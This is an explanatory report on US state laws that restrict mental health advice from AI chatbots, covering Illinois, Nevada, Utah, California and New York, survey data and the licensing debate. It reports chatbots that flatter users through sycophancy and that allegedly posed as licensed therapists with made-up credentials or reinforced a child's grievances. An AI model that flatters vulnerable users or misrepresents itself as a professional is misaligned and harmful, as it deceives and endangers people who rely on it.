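# US state laws restricting mental health advice from AI chatbots

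## Why states began to regulate mental health advice from chatbots

Since 2025, a growing number of US states have passed laws on what AI chatbots may offer people seeking help with their mental health. Chatbots are computer programs that use artificial intelligence to produce human-like conversation, and the best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some of the laws allow only licensed people to provide therapy. Others let chatbots discuss mental health but require the companies that run them to take precautions, and several add stricter rules for children.

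Stateline's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm*, a news report of 15 January 2026, linked these laws to the suicides of several young people, including Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine. Its reporter, Shalina Chatlani, wrote that states were acting to stop chatbots such as ChatGPT from offering mental health advice "to young users". She reported that Illinois and Nevada had "completely banned" the use of AI for behavioural health, which covers mental health and addiction care. New York and Utah had passed laws requiring a chatbot to tell users that it is not human, and New York also required chatbots to detect possible self-harm and refer users to a crisis line. She wrote that California and Pennsylvania might act next.

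None of those four laws applies only to young people. Illinois and Nevada bar AI from practising therapy on anyone, according to Quartz's guide to the state laws (2026). The disclosure duties in New York and Utah cover every user (Gluck and Fryc, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). Nevada's act also bars AI from doing the work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker in schools (Aldhalimi, *Governing AI for Mental Health*, 2026), but the rest of the act protects adults as much as children.

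Illinois's ban on companies offering AI therapy applies only when no licensed professional is involved, and therapists there may still use AI for administrative tasks, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. Many of the early state laws do not cover general chatbots whose makers do not market them for therapy, according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025), so these laws may not apply to ChatGPT.

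Chatlani's phrase better fits later laws, such as the one New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed on 28 October 2026. It prohibits a list of "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot interacts with anyone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The age limit matters because a state usually needs a stronger reason to restrict what adults may ask for than what children may ask for.

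### Three kinds of chatbot

Legislators have mostly written their bills around the terms "chatbots", "companion chatbots" and "mental health chatbots", according to *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that follows technology legislation.

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, can discuss almost anything, and users may bring up their troubles while using it for other things. A companion chatbot offers friendship, romance or emotional support. The usual examples are Replika and Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. A therapy chatbot is one that its maker builds or markets to treat or support mental health.

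Real products can fall into more than one of these categories. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey paper on US adults, lists both Replika and the therapy app Woebot as products explicitly marketed for mental health. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) opens with a chatbot character called "Psychologist", which describes itself as an expert in empathy and active listening and responds to sad or anxious messages with reassurance. A user could reasonably take it for a companion or a therapist.

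Statutes and bills also define companion chatbots differently. California's definition depends on whether the system can simulate a social relationship. New York's depends on how the system behaves, for example whether it retains information about the user between sessions. The definition in the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, depends on what the maker designed or marketed the product to do. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a definition based on capability may cover general-purpose assistants and tutoring tools whose main function is unrelated to companionship.

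Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model answers a user's message by producing a likely continuation of the conversation, a fragment at a time. After this initial training, developers adjust the model further, often by having people rate sample answers. People tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree with users and flatter them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

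A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user does little damage in most conversations. But a lonely teenager might write night after night that his friends despise him. The model predicts each reply from the conversation so far, and a reply that accepts his account fits that conversation more easily than one that disputes it. A good therapist would question the belief, and might call his parents or notice that he had stopped sleeping. The chatbot has only his side of the story, and perhaps no one else knows about the conversation.

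Mitch Prinstein, senior science adviser at the American Psychological Association, told Stateline that constant agreement from chatbots gives children "a false sense of intimacy and trust". Researchers affiliated with Brown University identified risks in AI counselling including simulated empathy, the reinforcement of harmful beliefs and poor responses in a crisis, according to a States Newsroom summary of their ethics analysis. On 10 December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies with similar concerns about sycophantic and delusional outputs, according to HMP Global's *US state attorneys-general demand better AI safeguards* (2026).

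Training produces this habit and can also weaken it. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had worked with clinicians to teach its model to recognise distress, calm conversations down and point people towards professional care. Newer chatbots may therefore behave differently from their 2024 versions, which makes it harder to write a rule that will remain suitable.

### How states license therapists

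American states reserve therapy for people they have licensed. State statutes define each profession's scope of practice, meaning the services its members may provide, and generally forbid anyone else to provide those services or use the professional title. Psychologists, counsellors and clinical social workers typically must earn a graduate degree, complete supervised practice and pass an exam. Psychiatrists are physicians and hold a medical licence.

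A licensing board admits applicants, writes rules for practitioners and hears complaints against them. Its members are often practising clinicians and some members of the public, Aldhalimi notes. If a therapist breaks the rules, the board can reprimand the therapist or suspend or revoke the licence. Boards have begun to use these powers on AI. Arizona's Board of Behavioral Health Examiners has adopted a rule that, from 1 January 2027, requires professionals to obtain and document a client's informed consent before providing services that involve AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A licence is normally valid only in the state that issued it, but 46 jurisdictions have passed legislation to join a compact that lets psychologists see clients in other member states, mostly by video or telephone.

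A licensed therapist must treat clients with the skill expected of a competent member of the profession, and a client harmed by careless treatment can sue for malpractice. The therapist must also keep what the client reveals confidential, with exceptions such as suspected child abuse, which the law requires therapists to report. Federal law gives extra protection to the notes of psychotherapy sessions.

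Professional licensing and malpractice law were designed for people and the clinics that employ them. A chatbot has taken no exam and has no licence for a board to suspend, and a board's authority over its licensees does not ordinarily extend to a software company in another state. It is also unclear what legal claim a user could bring if a chatbot's advice harmed them. *Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues, 2025) reviewed bills from all 50 states and found that most states had not settled how malpractice law applies to AI, so a court might treat a chatbot as a product, a clinical tool or a service.

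The same review found gaps in confidentiality and reporting. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers health providers and insurers but leaves out many app developers. Almost none of the bills would have given the transcript of a therapy-like chat the protection that a therapist's notes receive. Of the 143 bills that Shumate and colleagues judged relevant, one dealt with an operator's duty to report signs of abuse or neglect.

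Federal agencies do not fill these gaps. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices and the Federal Trade Commission pursues deceptive business practices, but a company can often avoid the rules for medical technology by selling its chatbot as a "wellness" product. Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia legislator, told Stateline that Congress had been slow even to draft language on the subject and that states had "no choice but to fill in that gap".

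Pennsylvania has tried to regulate mental health advice from chatbots under an existing law. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, for practising medicine without a licence. One of the company's chatbots had allegedly posed as a psychiatrist and given a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. No court had found a violation when Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) described the case.

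Other states have written new statutes, and Aldhalimi sees two models among the early ones. Illinois built on professional licensing. It keeps psychotherapy a protected activity, and the department that regulates the professions enforces the law. Utah treated the chatbot as a consumer product and gave enforcement to its consumer protection agency. Nevada combined the two models in one act. New York passed a consumer protection law for companion chatbots, and its legislators proposed a separate bill on therapy.

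### How many young people ask chatbots for advice

The best evidence on use comes from two national surveys by the research organisation RAND and its partners. In February and March 2025, they asked young people aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. After weighting to match the population, 13.1% of the 1,058 respondents had. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), published in JAMA Network Open, estimated that this represented about 5.4 million people.

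The team repeated the survey in November 2025. They invited 1,727 members of a standing RAND panel, which recruits households at random from postal records, and 1,009 completed the online questionnaire. This time 19.2% said they had asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationally. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reported this in JAMA Pediatrics in June 2026. The share who had asked a chatbot is close to the 19.8% who receive counselling from a mental health professional, though asking a chatbot a single question is not equivalent to a course of counselling.

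The rise from 13.1% to 19.2% in about nine months is large, but the two surveys are not perfectly comparable. The second added "stressed" to the list of feelings, and Character.AI and Meta AI to its examples.

The share of young people who regularly sought advice from chatbots hardly changed between the two surveys. Among users, 65.5% sought advice at least monthly in the first survey and 42.8% did in the second. This works out to 8.6% of all respondents in early 2025 and 8.2% in November, or about one in twelve each time. The growth came from people who asked less than once a month. In the second survey, 5.8% of users asked daily or almost daily.

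In November, 25.0% of users rated the advice very helpful, 66.7% somewhat helpful, and 8.3% unhelpful. Yet 63.3% had told nobody that they were using a chatbot for mental health advice. Those who had told someone mostly told a friend; 16.4% of users had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician.

Use of chatbots for mental health advice was highest, at 24.1%, among those aged 18 to 21, whom most laws for minors would not protect. Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of consulting a chatbot as those who had not, after adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics. At least some of them, then, used a chatbot in addition to talking to a professional. Others may have had no other help. In the national figures that McBain and colleagues cite, 40% of adolescents with a major depressive episode received no mental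 health care.

These surveys cannot show whether the advice was good. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) warns that the high ratings may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. The researchers did not ask which chatbot people had used or how they fared afterwards, and they had no diagnoses. People can feel "sad, angry, nervous, or stressed" because of an argument with a friend or a severe depression, so the 8.2 million is not a count of people in danger. About four in ten of those invited to the second survey did not complete it, and their habits may differ.

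### From a few bills to a national wave

State legislators were slow at first to pass laws affecting AI in mental health. Shumate and colleagues searched a legislative database for bills introduced between January 2022 and 19 May 2025 that mentioned both AI and health. They read 793 bills and found 143 that could affect AI in mental health. Twenty of these, in 11 states, had become law.

Only three of those 20 laws, from Utah and New York, explicitly mentioned mental health. The other 17 were broader laws, on subjects such as data privacy or health care in general, that incidentally affected it. Stateline's description of all 20 as "direct and explicit" attempts to regulate mental health interactions is a misreading. The search closed before Nevada and Illinois passed their acts in the summer of 2025.

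In 2025, chatbot bills made up only 3.8% of the state AI bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), and five states passed laws specifically about chatbots. By March 2026, the Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, of which Democrats had introduced 53% and Republicans 46%. The latest edition of its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 bills in 37 states for the year. The number of bills grew despite a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump sought to override state AI laws.

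Other surveys of state legislation differ in scope. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) covers companion chatbots, while Manatt Health, a consultancy, tracked chatbot bills as part of its work on health care. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts states with laws on companion chatbots, and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counts states with laws on AI therapy.

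| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumate and colleagues | Bills that could affect AI in mental health, directly or not | January 2022 to 19 May 2025 | 143 bills; 20 laws in 11 states |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills specifically about chatbots | 2026 | Nearly 126 bills in 37 states |
| Brennen | Companion chatbot bills | 2026, to 1 July | More than 100 bills; 14 laws |
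| Manatt Health | Chatbot bills, in a review of health care legislation | 2026, to mid-year | 86 bills; 8 laws in 7 states |
| Tobey and colleagues | States with a companion law | To September 2026 | 12 states |
| Ruder | States with a therapy law | To November 2026 | 7 states |

These counts used different rules, so they cannot be added together, and the fall from 143 to 126 does not show that interest declined. Shumate and colleagues included general AI bills from a period of more than three years, whereas the Future of Privacy Forum counts a single year and leaves out any bill that does not define or single out chatbots. Its August 2026 list of enacted laws therefore omitted Illinois, Nevada, Tennessee and Vermont, although all four restrict AI therapy. Ruder's seven "bans" also differ in strength. Tennessee's forbids AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals,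 while Maine's prohibits AI from providing therapy at all, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).

Regulation spread from state to state. In May 2025, Shumate and colleagues found 12 states with no relevant bills. By September 2026, four of the 12 had passed laws: Idaho, Iowa and Oregon on companion chatbots, and Tennessee on therapy.

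## The case for leaving therapy to licensed people

Supporters of therapy laws argue that a company selling therapy through software should not face looser rules than a person who offers it face to face. Anyone who practises as a psychologist without a licence breaks the law, however kind or well-read they are. Supporters want the same rule for chatbots that offer this service, because the danger to the client is the same.

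The American Psychological Association, the main professional body for US psychologists, made this argument in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission in December 2024, months before Nevada and Illinois passed their acts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on AI therapy, quotes the letter extensively. The association worried about "entertainment" chatbots that claim to be companions or therapists. It reasoned that states license professionals to protect consumers, so licensing laws stop unqualified people from calling themselves psychologists and acting as if they were. Chatbots may fall outside those laws only because they are not human, and the association saw "a compelling legal argument" for applying the same prohibitions to them.

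The committee's analysis gives two examples from lawsuits against Character.AI. Sewell Setzer's mother alleged that a chatbot had falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. In the other, the parents of an autistic boy in Texas found that he had been confiding in a chatbot character presented as a psychologist about his conflict with them. According to court documents, the chatbot told him that his childhood had been "robbed" from him and asked whether he felt it was too late to get it back. A psychologist who spoke to a child like that could face a licensing board complaint, and anyone who falsely claimed a licence could face prosecution.

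Supporters also point to what a therapist brings to the work. Steve Padilla, the San Diego Democrat who wrote the California bill, listed clinical judgement, training, a duty of care and human instinct, and wrote that AI "does not carry the legal or ethical responsibilities of a licensed professional". The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses counsellors, social workers and family therapists, quotes him in its analysis of the bill, *SB 903* (2026).

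Two of the bill's sponsors, the California Psychological Association and the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, also wrote that AI relies on patterns in data and cannot reliably recognise a crisis or the subtle cues that experienced clinicians learn to notice. A therapist might notice that a client's voice has changed or that she has stopped making eye contact. If he thinks she is in immediate danger, he can call emergency services, contact her family or arrange a hospital assessment.

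These arguments rest on two separate claims. The first is that chatbots do the work badly. Many clinicians believe this. The Assembly committee's analysis cites a survey in which half of the psychiatrists and over 70% of the counsellors worried that AI would worsen mental health overall. But the survey measured only opinion, and the chatbots might replace the respondents' own work. The analysis also cites early studies in which therapy chatbots produced small to moderate improvements in symptoms, about half the effect of conventional cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment that aims to change harmful patterns of thought. Better software could also weaken the first claim over time.

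The second claim is that nobody answers for a chatbot's mistakes the way a therapist answers for hers. This claim does not depend on how good the chatbot is. Surgeons need licences even though most operations go well, because patients cannot judge a surgeon's competence beforehand and need some recourse afterwards. A depressed or frightened client is in a similar position. This is the stronger of the two claims, but it supports requiring that someone be accountable more directly than requiring that a human conduct the therapy.

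### What the Illinois act forbids

Illinois passed HB 1806, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (Public Act 104-0054), in August 2025. Bob Morgan, the state representative who sponsored it, spoke at the time of "horror stories" in which AI had pretended to be a licensed therapist.

The act's central clause forbids any person or organisation from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The clause mentions internet-based AI but applies equally to unlicensed humans. The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health, and critics dispute the breadth of that definition.

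With that clause alone, a company might have hired one psychologist to put her name to a chatbot with thousands of clients. The act prevents this by limiting what therapists may hand over to AI. A licensed professional may not allow AI to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate with clients therapeutically in any form;
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
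- detect emotions or mental states.

Only the third has an exception for work the therapist checks. A therapist may ask AI to draft a treatment plan and then correct it, but she may not let a chatbot counsel her client between appointments, even if she reads the whole conversation the next morning.

The act allows therapists to use AI for two kinds of task. "Administrative support" covers scheduling, billing and messages about practical arrangements. "Supplementary support" includes keeping records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data to track a client's progress, and finding outside services for a referral. The therapist remains fully responsible for whatever the system produces and for how it uses the data.

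Before a therapist uses AI in a session that she records or transcribes, she must tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what purpose, and the client must agree in writing. Clicking "accept" on general terms of use or closing a pop-up window does not count as consent. The client can withdraw consent later.

A counsellor in Chicago can lawfully use software to transcribe a session and draft a summary for her to check if she has explained this to her client on a form and he has signed it. She would break the law if she also used the software to rate how anxious the client sounded, even if the rating was accurate and helped her.

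The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that are open to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. Peer support means help from people who have lived through mental illness or addiction. A meditation app or a workbook on anxiety can therefore stay on sale if its publisher does not present it as therapy.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which also oversees the state's therapists, can investigate violations of the act and impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each one. Its authority under the act covers companies as well as licence holders, which partly solves the problem licensing boards face when there is no licence to suspend.

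### Laws about what companies claim and build

Nevada's AB 406, in force since July 2025, regulates companies according to what they say about their products and what they have designed those products to do, while Illinois's rule depends on whether a company provides or offers therapy.

An AI provider in Nevada may not state or imply that its system can provide professional mental health care, or that users can get such care by talking to it. The provider also may not call the system, or any character within it, a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or similar professional. The act bars providers from offering a system that they have specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. The maximum civil penalty is $15,000 per violation, compared with $10,000 in Illinois.

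The programming rule matters because a company could otherwise delete the word "therapist" from its advertisements and leave the product unchanged. Training a chatbot to take users through a course of treatment for depression counts as specifically programming it for that purpose, but the rule may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that happens to comfort a depressed user.

Nevada also bars the professionals themselves from using AI to provide care directly to a patient. They may use it for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and organising notes, provided they check the results. On the same reasoning, the act bars a school district that cannot fill a counsellor's post from using a chatbot instead.

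Tennessee's SB 1580, passed in 2026, is narrower. It covers advertising and other claims that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. A company can comply by changing how it describes the product, without changing the chatbot's conversations. The law protects people from being misled about whom they are talking to, but it does little for users who know the chatbot is a machine and rely on it anyway.

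California has had a comparable law, AB 489, since 1 January 2026. It bars AI developers and the businesses that use their systems from implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. It covers every health profession and applies to a chatbot's replies as well as to advertisements. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, and the relevant licensing board can ask a court for an injunction.

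### Why the counts of therapy bans differ

Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont joined Illinois and Nevada on the list that Ruder published in November 2026. Rhode Island (S 2197) and Vermont adapted the Illinois model.

Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, count at least eight therapy laws. One of them, Utah's, regulates therapy chatbots but does not ban them.

Ruder includes Tennessee but leaves out California, although California's AB 489 also restricts what companies claim. Both states would count if the list covered every state that bars chatbots from posing as therapists, and neither would if it covered only states where a company may not provide AI therapy under any description.

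### California's bill and its veto

California came close to adopting the Illinois model in 2026. Padilla, who had written the state's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, introduced SB 903 on 21 January under the same name as the Illinois act. Its four sponsors were the psychologists' association, the family therapists' association, the California Behavioral Health Association, which represents agencies that provide care, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers.

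The April 2026 version of SB 903 would have barred anyone from using, advertising or offering psychotherapy, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it, according to the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 39–0 in May. Amendments then changed how it worked, partly because of drafting errors.

By June the bill defined "use of artificial intelligence" as using AI for administrative or supplementary support, and restricted that use. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that this appeared to leave every other use unrestricted, including handing psychotherapy over to AI entirely. A July amendment removed the definition and limited anyone who provides or facilitates psychotherapy to using AI only for those two kinds of support.

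The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, also barred anyone from advertising or claiming to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot. It required a licensed professional's review and approval before AI could make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or judge how urgently a person needed care. No one could use AI to record or transcribe a session without the client's consent, and a client who refused would keep all rights to care.

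California's SB 903 was in some respects more permissive than the Illinois act. Illinois bans emotion detection outright, while SB 903 would have allowed it with a professional's approval. The bill also exempted chatbots that the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared to communicate with patients for therapy, if they complied with HIPAA. Its sponsors were therefore willing to accept some therapy without a therapist, if a federal regulator had examined the product first.

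The bill's opponents, all of whom opposed it "unless amended", included technology and business groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, and the telehealth company Teladoc. The most detailed objection came from the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association. They argued that existing law already prohibited psychotherapy by AI, because nobody may provide or advertise a licensed service without a licence. They said a second prohibition would be redundant and might interfere with the first. They also feared that the bill would restrict tools used to ask patients about their symptoms and direct them to the right clinic.

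The legislature partly addressed the second complaint. The final text allowed AI to give a patient a standard questionnaire, add up the score and send it to a professional, as long as the software did not use the score to decide anything about the patient. AI could also book appointments and suggest that someone who described serious problems speak to a licensed professional.

The first complaint is harder to assess. California forbids unlicensed practice, but its enforcement tools are dated. A board with probable cause to believe that someone is advertising services without a licence can order them to stop and to disconnect the advertised telephone number. It can also fine an unlicensed practitioner up to $5,000. No one has established that a company practises psychology when its chatbot talks like a psychologist, and Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character Technologies over a chatbot psychiatrist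 had not settled the equivalent question about medicine when Manatt Health described it. A statute that named AI would have let California avoid that argument.

It would not have solved every enforcement problem. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences pointed out that several boards license people to do psychotherapy, including those for medicine, psychology and nursing. If a chatbot offered therapy without claiming a particular profession, it was unclear which board should act. The final text let the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs decide. The Board of Behavioral Sciences had also asked for written consent to recording, as in Illinois, but the legislature kept the option of verbal consent.

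The board currently learns little about chatbots from the complaints it receives. Over the previous year it had received "a few" about AI in therapy, and the three it described all concerned human therapists. One had used AI to write notes after the client declined, another had accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI system, and a third had used AI to guide a session. People may not think to complain to a licensing board about an app, as they would about their therapist.

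The Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 on 30 August, and the Senate approved the amended bill 40 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, but LegiScan's history of the bill doesn't include his reasons. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, and SB 903 passed with far more than that, but overrides are rare.

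Newsom approved other restrictions on AI in the same month. He signed SB 1119, on children and companion chatbots, on 10 September, and on the day of the veto he signed a law limiting employers' reliance on automated decisions, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes. He also signed AB 1979, which The Professions Cloud's guidance for therapists, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026), covers alongside SB 903. The veto left AB 489's restriction on claims and the older licensing laws in force.

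| State and measure | In force | What it bars | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 | August 2025 | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts; therapeutic communication by AI | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada, AB 406 | July 2025 | Claiming that AI provides professional mental health care; offering AI specifically programmed to provide it | Up to $15,000 per violation |
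| California, AB 489 | January 2026 | Implying that a licensed human provides an AI system's care or advice | Injunctions and other remedies through licensing boards |
| California, SB 903 | Vetoed | Offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots; using AI in psychotherapy beyond support tasks, with exceptions | Would have been injunctions and other remedies through licensing boards |

### Whether licensing protects clients or therapists' incomes

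Critics of professional licensing argue that the groups backing these laws want the state to keep a cheap competitor out of their market. Every licensing requirement limits the number of people who can offer a service, and so tends to raise its price. A chatbot that costs little or nothing threatens those higher prices. Three of SB 903's four sponsors represent therapists or the agencies that employ them, and the fourth is a union of health workers.

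The sponsors reply that the bill would have let therapists use AI and restricted only the use of AI to replace them. Le Ondra Clark Harvey, chief executive of the California Behavioral Health Association, said the bill balanced consumer protection with "expanding access to tools that complement trained behavioral health professionals". Joy Alafia, who directs the family therapists' association, said that clients put their trust in the human on the other side of the conversation. Both statements appear in a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*. The charge of protecting incomes also applies to companies that sell AI therapy, and Padilla argued that the state must not put commercial interests above people's wellbeing.

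The record gives some support to the sponsors' reply. The bill did not restrict religious counselling, peer support or self-help materials, although these can be cheap alternatives to a therapist. Its supporters also included the state parent-teacher association, Oakland Privacy and the Alliance for Children's Rights, which do not depend on therapists' fees. And a rule can benefit therapists while protecting their clients, as medical licensing does for doctors and patients.

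A ban's treatment of federally approved products helps show whether it is stricter than it needs to be, which its supporters' motives cannot do. If the aim is to protect clients from untested and unaccountable treatment, a product that has passed a demanding review, and whose maker is accountable for its failures, should be able to qualify for an exception. SB 903, the bill that California's governor vetoed, left that possibility open. The Illinois act has no such exception, so even a chatbot that matched a good therapist in clinical trials could not treat anyone there. The objection about incomes is therefore stronger against the Illinois act than against SB 903.

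## The case for safeguards instead of a ban

People already tell chatbots about their grief, panic and suicidal thoughts, and a ban on AI therapy will not stop them. The ban removes products sold as therapy but leaves most general-purpose chatbots available. A woman in Illinois who can't buy an AI therapist can still describe her panic attacks to ChatGPT. Supporters of safeguards conclude that the law should make these conversations safer and more honest.

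*AI Chatbots* (2026), prepared for Virginia legislators by the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a Pew survey in which 14% of US adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. It also cites an American Psychological Association survey in which 35% of psychologists reported that patients had turned to chatbots as an additional mental health professional.

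JCOTS also concluded that policy cannot usefully separate "AI companions" from other chatbots that people use for companionship. It traced the risks to the underlying language models and to design features such as constant agreement and tactics that prolong a conversation. If that is right, rules on how chatbots behave will cover more of the dangerous conversations than rules on how companies market them.

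Supporters doubt that companies will fix these features voluntarily. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill on children and chatbots, describes a Stanford study of sycophancy, which found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often, on average, than human answers. Even one conversation with a sycophantic AI left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, yet users came to trust such systems more. A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may therefore lose customers unless the law also applies to its competitors.

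California Governor Gavin Newsom favored safeguards over a ban in October 2025, when he signed SB 243, the state's companion chatbot law, and hours later vetoed a stricter bill. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Newsday (2025) reported that Newsom feared the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors.

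### Utah's bargain with developers

Utah's HB 452, in force since 7 May 2025, is the earliest of the therapy laws and permits therapy chatbots under certain conditions. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), the text of the act, defines a "mental health chatbot" as a system that uses generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. The definition also requires that the supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that the system can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition.

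An app that promises to talk users through their panic attacks clearly meets both tests. The act does not cover software that only plays scripted material, such as guided meditations, or that only matches people with human therapists. It is less clear whether the act covers general-purpose chatbots. Because the second test can depend on what a reasonable person believes, the act may still apply to a company that leaves the word "therapy" out of its advertisements.

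Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before a user first gets access, at the start of any conversation after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. Someone who talks to one every night may therefore see the notice only once. A separate 2025 Utah law, SB 226, narrowed a general duty to disclose AI at the outset to "high risk" uses such as medical, legal and mental health advice, the Standard-Examiner reported.

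HB 452 also protects users' privacy. A supplier may not sell or share a user's identifiable health information or anything the user types. It may still share health information with a health care provider if the user consents, with the user's health plan at the user's request, or with a contractor that needs it to run the chatbot. When a contractor receives the information, both it and the supplier must follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules.

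The chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation only if it labels the ad and discloses any sponsorship. The company may not use what the user writes to choose the product or tailor the pitch. If a man writes that he hasn't slept for a week, the company cannot use that message to show him an ad for sleeping pills. The chatbot can still suggest that he see a therapist, and can name one.

Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation, and a court can order the supplier to give up money it made by breaking the law. Users cannot sue under the act, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025).

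The most unusual part of HB 452 deals with licensing. A company whose chatbot strays into therapy could face a claim that it practised without a licence. The act gives such a company an affirmative defence, meaning a set of facts that defeats the claim if the company proves them. The company must show that it:

- wrote and put into practice a safety policy that meets the act's requirements;
- kept records of the underlying AI models, training data, privacy compliance and continuing safety work;
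- filed the policy with the state;
- was following the whole policy at the time of the alleged violation.

The policy must describe fifteen kinds of procedure. Licensed therapists must help develop and review the chatbot. The company must have a way for users to report harmful conversations, a protocol for responding in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and a procedure for putting users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. It must also test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist.

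Under HB 452, that last standard and the involvement of therapists are conditions of the defence, although KUER's *Utah’s AI office laid out mental health best practices* (2025) presented them as outright requirements. Failing to file a policy does not itself violate the act, but a company that hasn't filed one can't use the defence against a licensing claim. The crisis protocol is also a condition of the defence, so Utah encourages companies to have one, while New York and California require it. The defence does not excuse a breach of the rules on disclosure, data or advertising, so a company with an exemplary safety policy can still be liable for selling transcripts.

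The design came from talks between Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the businesses it might regulate. The state created the office in 2024, and mental health was its first priority. Margaret Woolley Busse, who heads the state's Department of Commerce, told KUER that some existing regulations "never contemplated" generative AI and could hold back research. The office's director, Zach Boyd, expected Congress to move very slowly and saw the states as the place to experiment.

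Late in 2024 the office signed an agreement with ElizaChat, a company developing a wellness app for schools to offer teenagers. ElizaChat had designed the app to avoid providing therapy that requires a license, but worried that the app might do so by accident. The state gave the company 30 days to correct any such lapse. In return, ElizaChat agreed to share data and follow a safety plan, which included a procedure for referring severe cases to trusted adults. HB 452 similarly offers other developers legal protection in return for safety work.

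Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, praised the comparison with human therapists. He told MultiState that policymakers often demand perfection from AI, as when they expect driverless cars to have no accidents. The comparison is fair in principle, since therapists make mistakes too, but it is hard to apply. A company would need to know how often comparable clients are harmed in ordinary therapy, and HB 452 doesn't prescribe a test for this or require an outside auditor. The defence also fails if a company departs from its own policy, so a cautious company has a reason to promise as little as the act allows.

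### The companion laws of New York and California

New York and California regulate companion chatbots, whose makers may never mention mental health. New York's article 47 has applied since 5 November 2025. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines these chatbots as systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

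A chatbot that remembers its user's divorce and asks the next morning how she slept fits that description, but one that only answers her questions may not. The article also excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so makers of general-purpose chatbots could argue that it does not apply to them.

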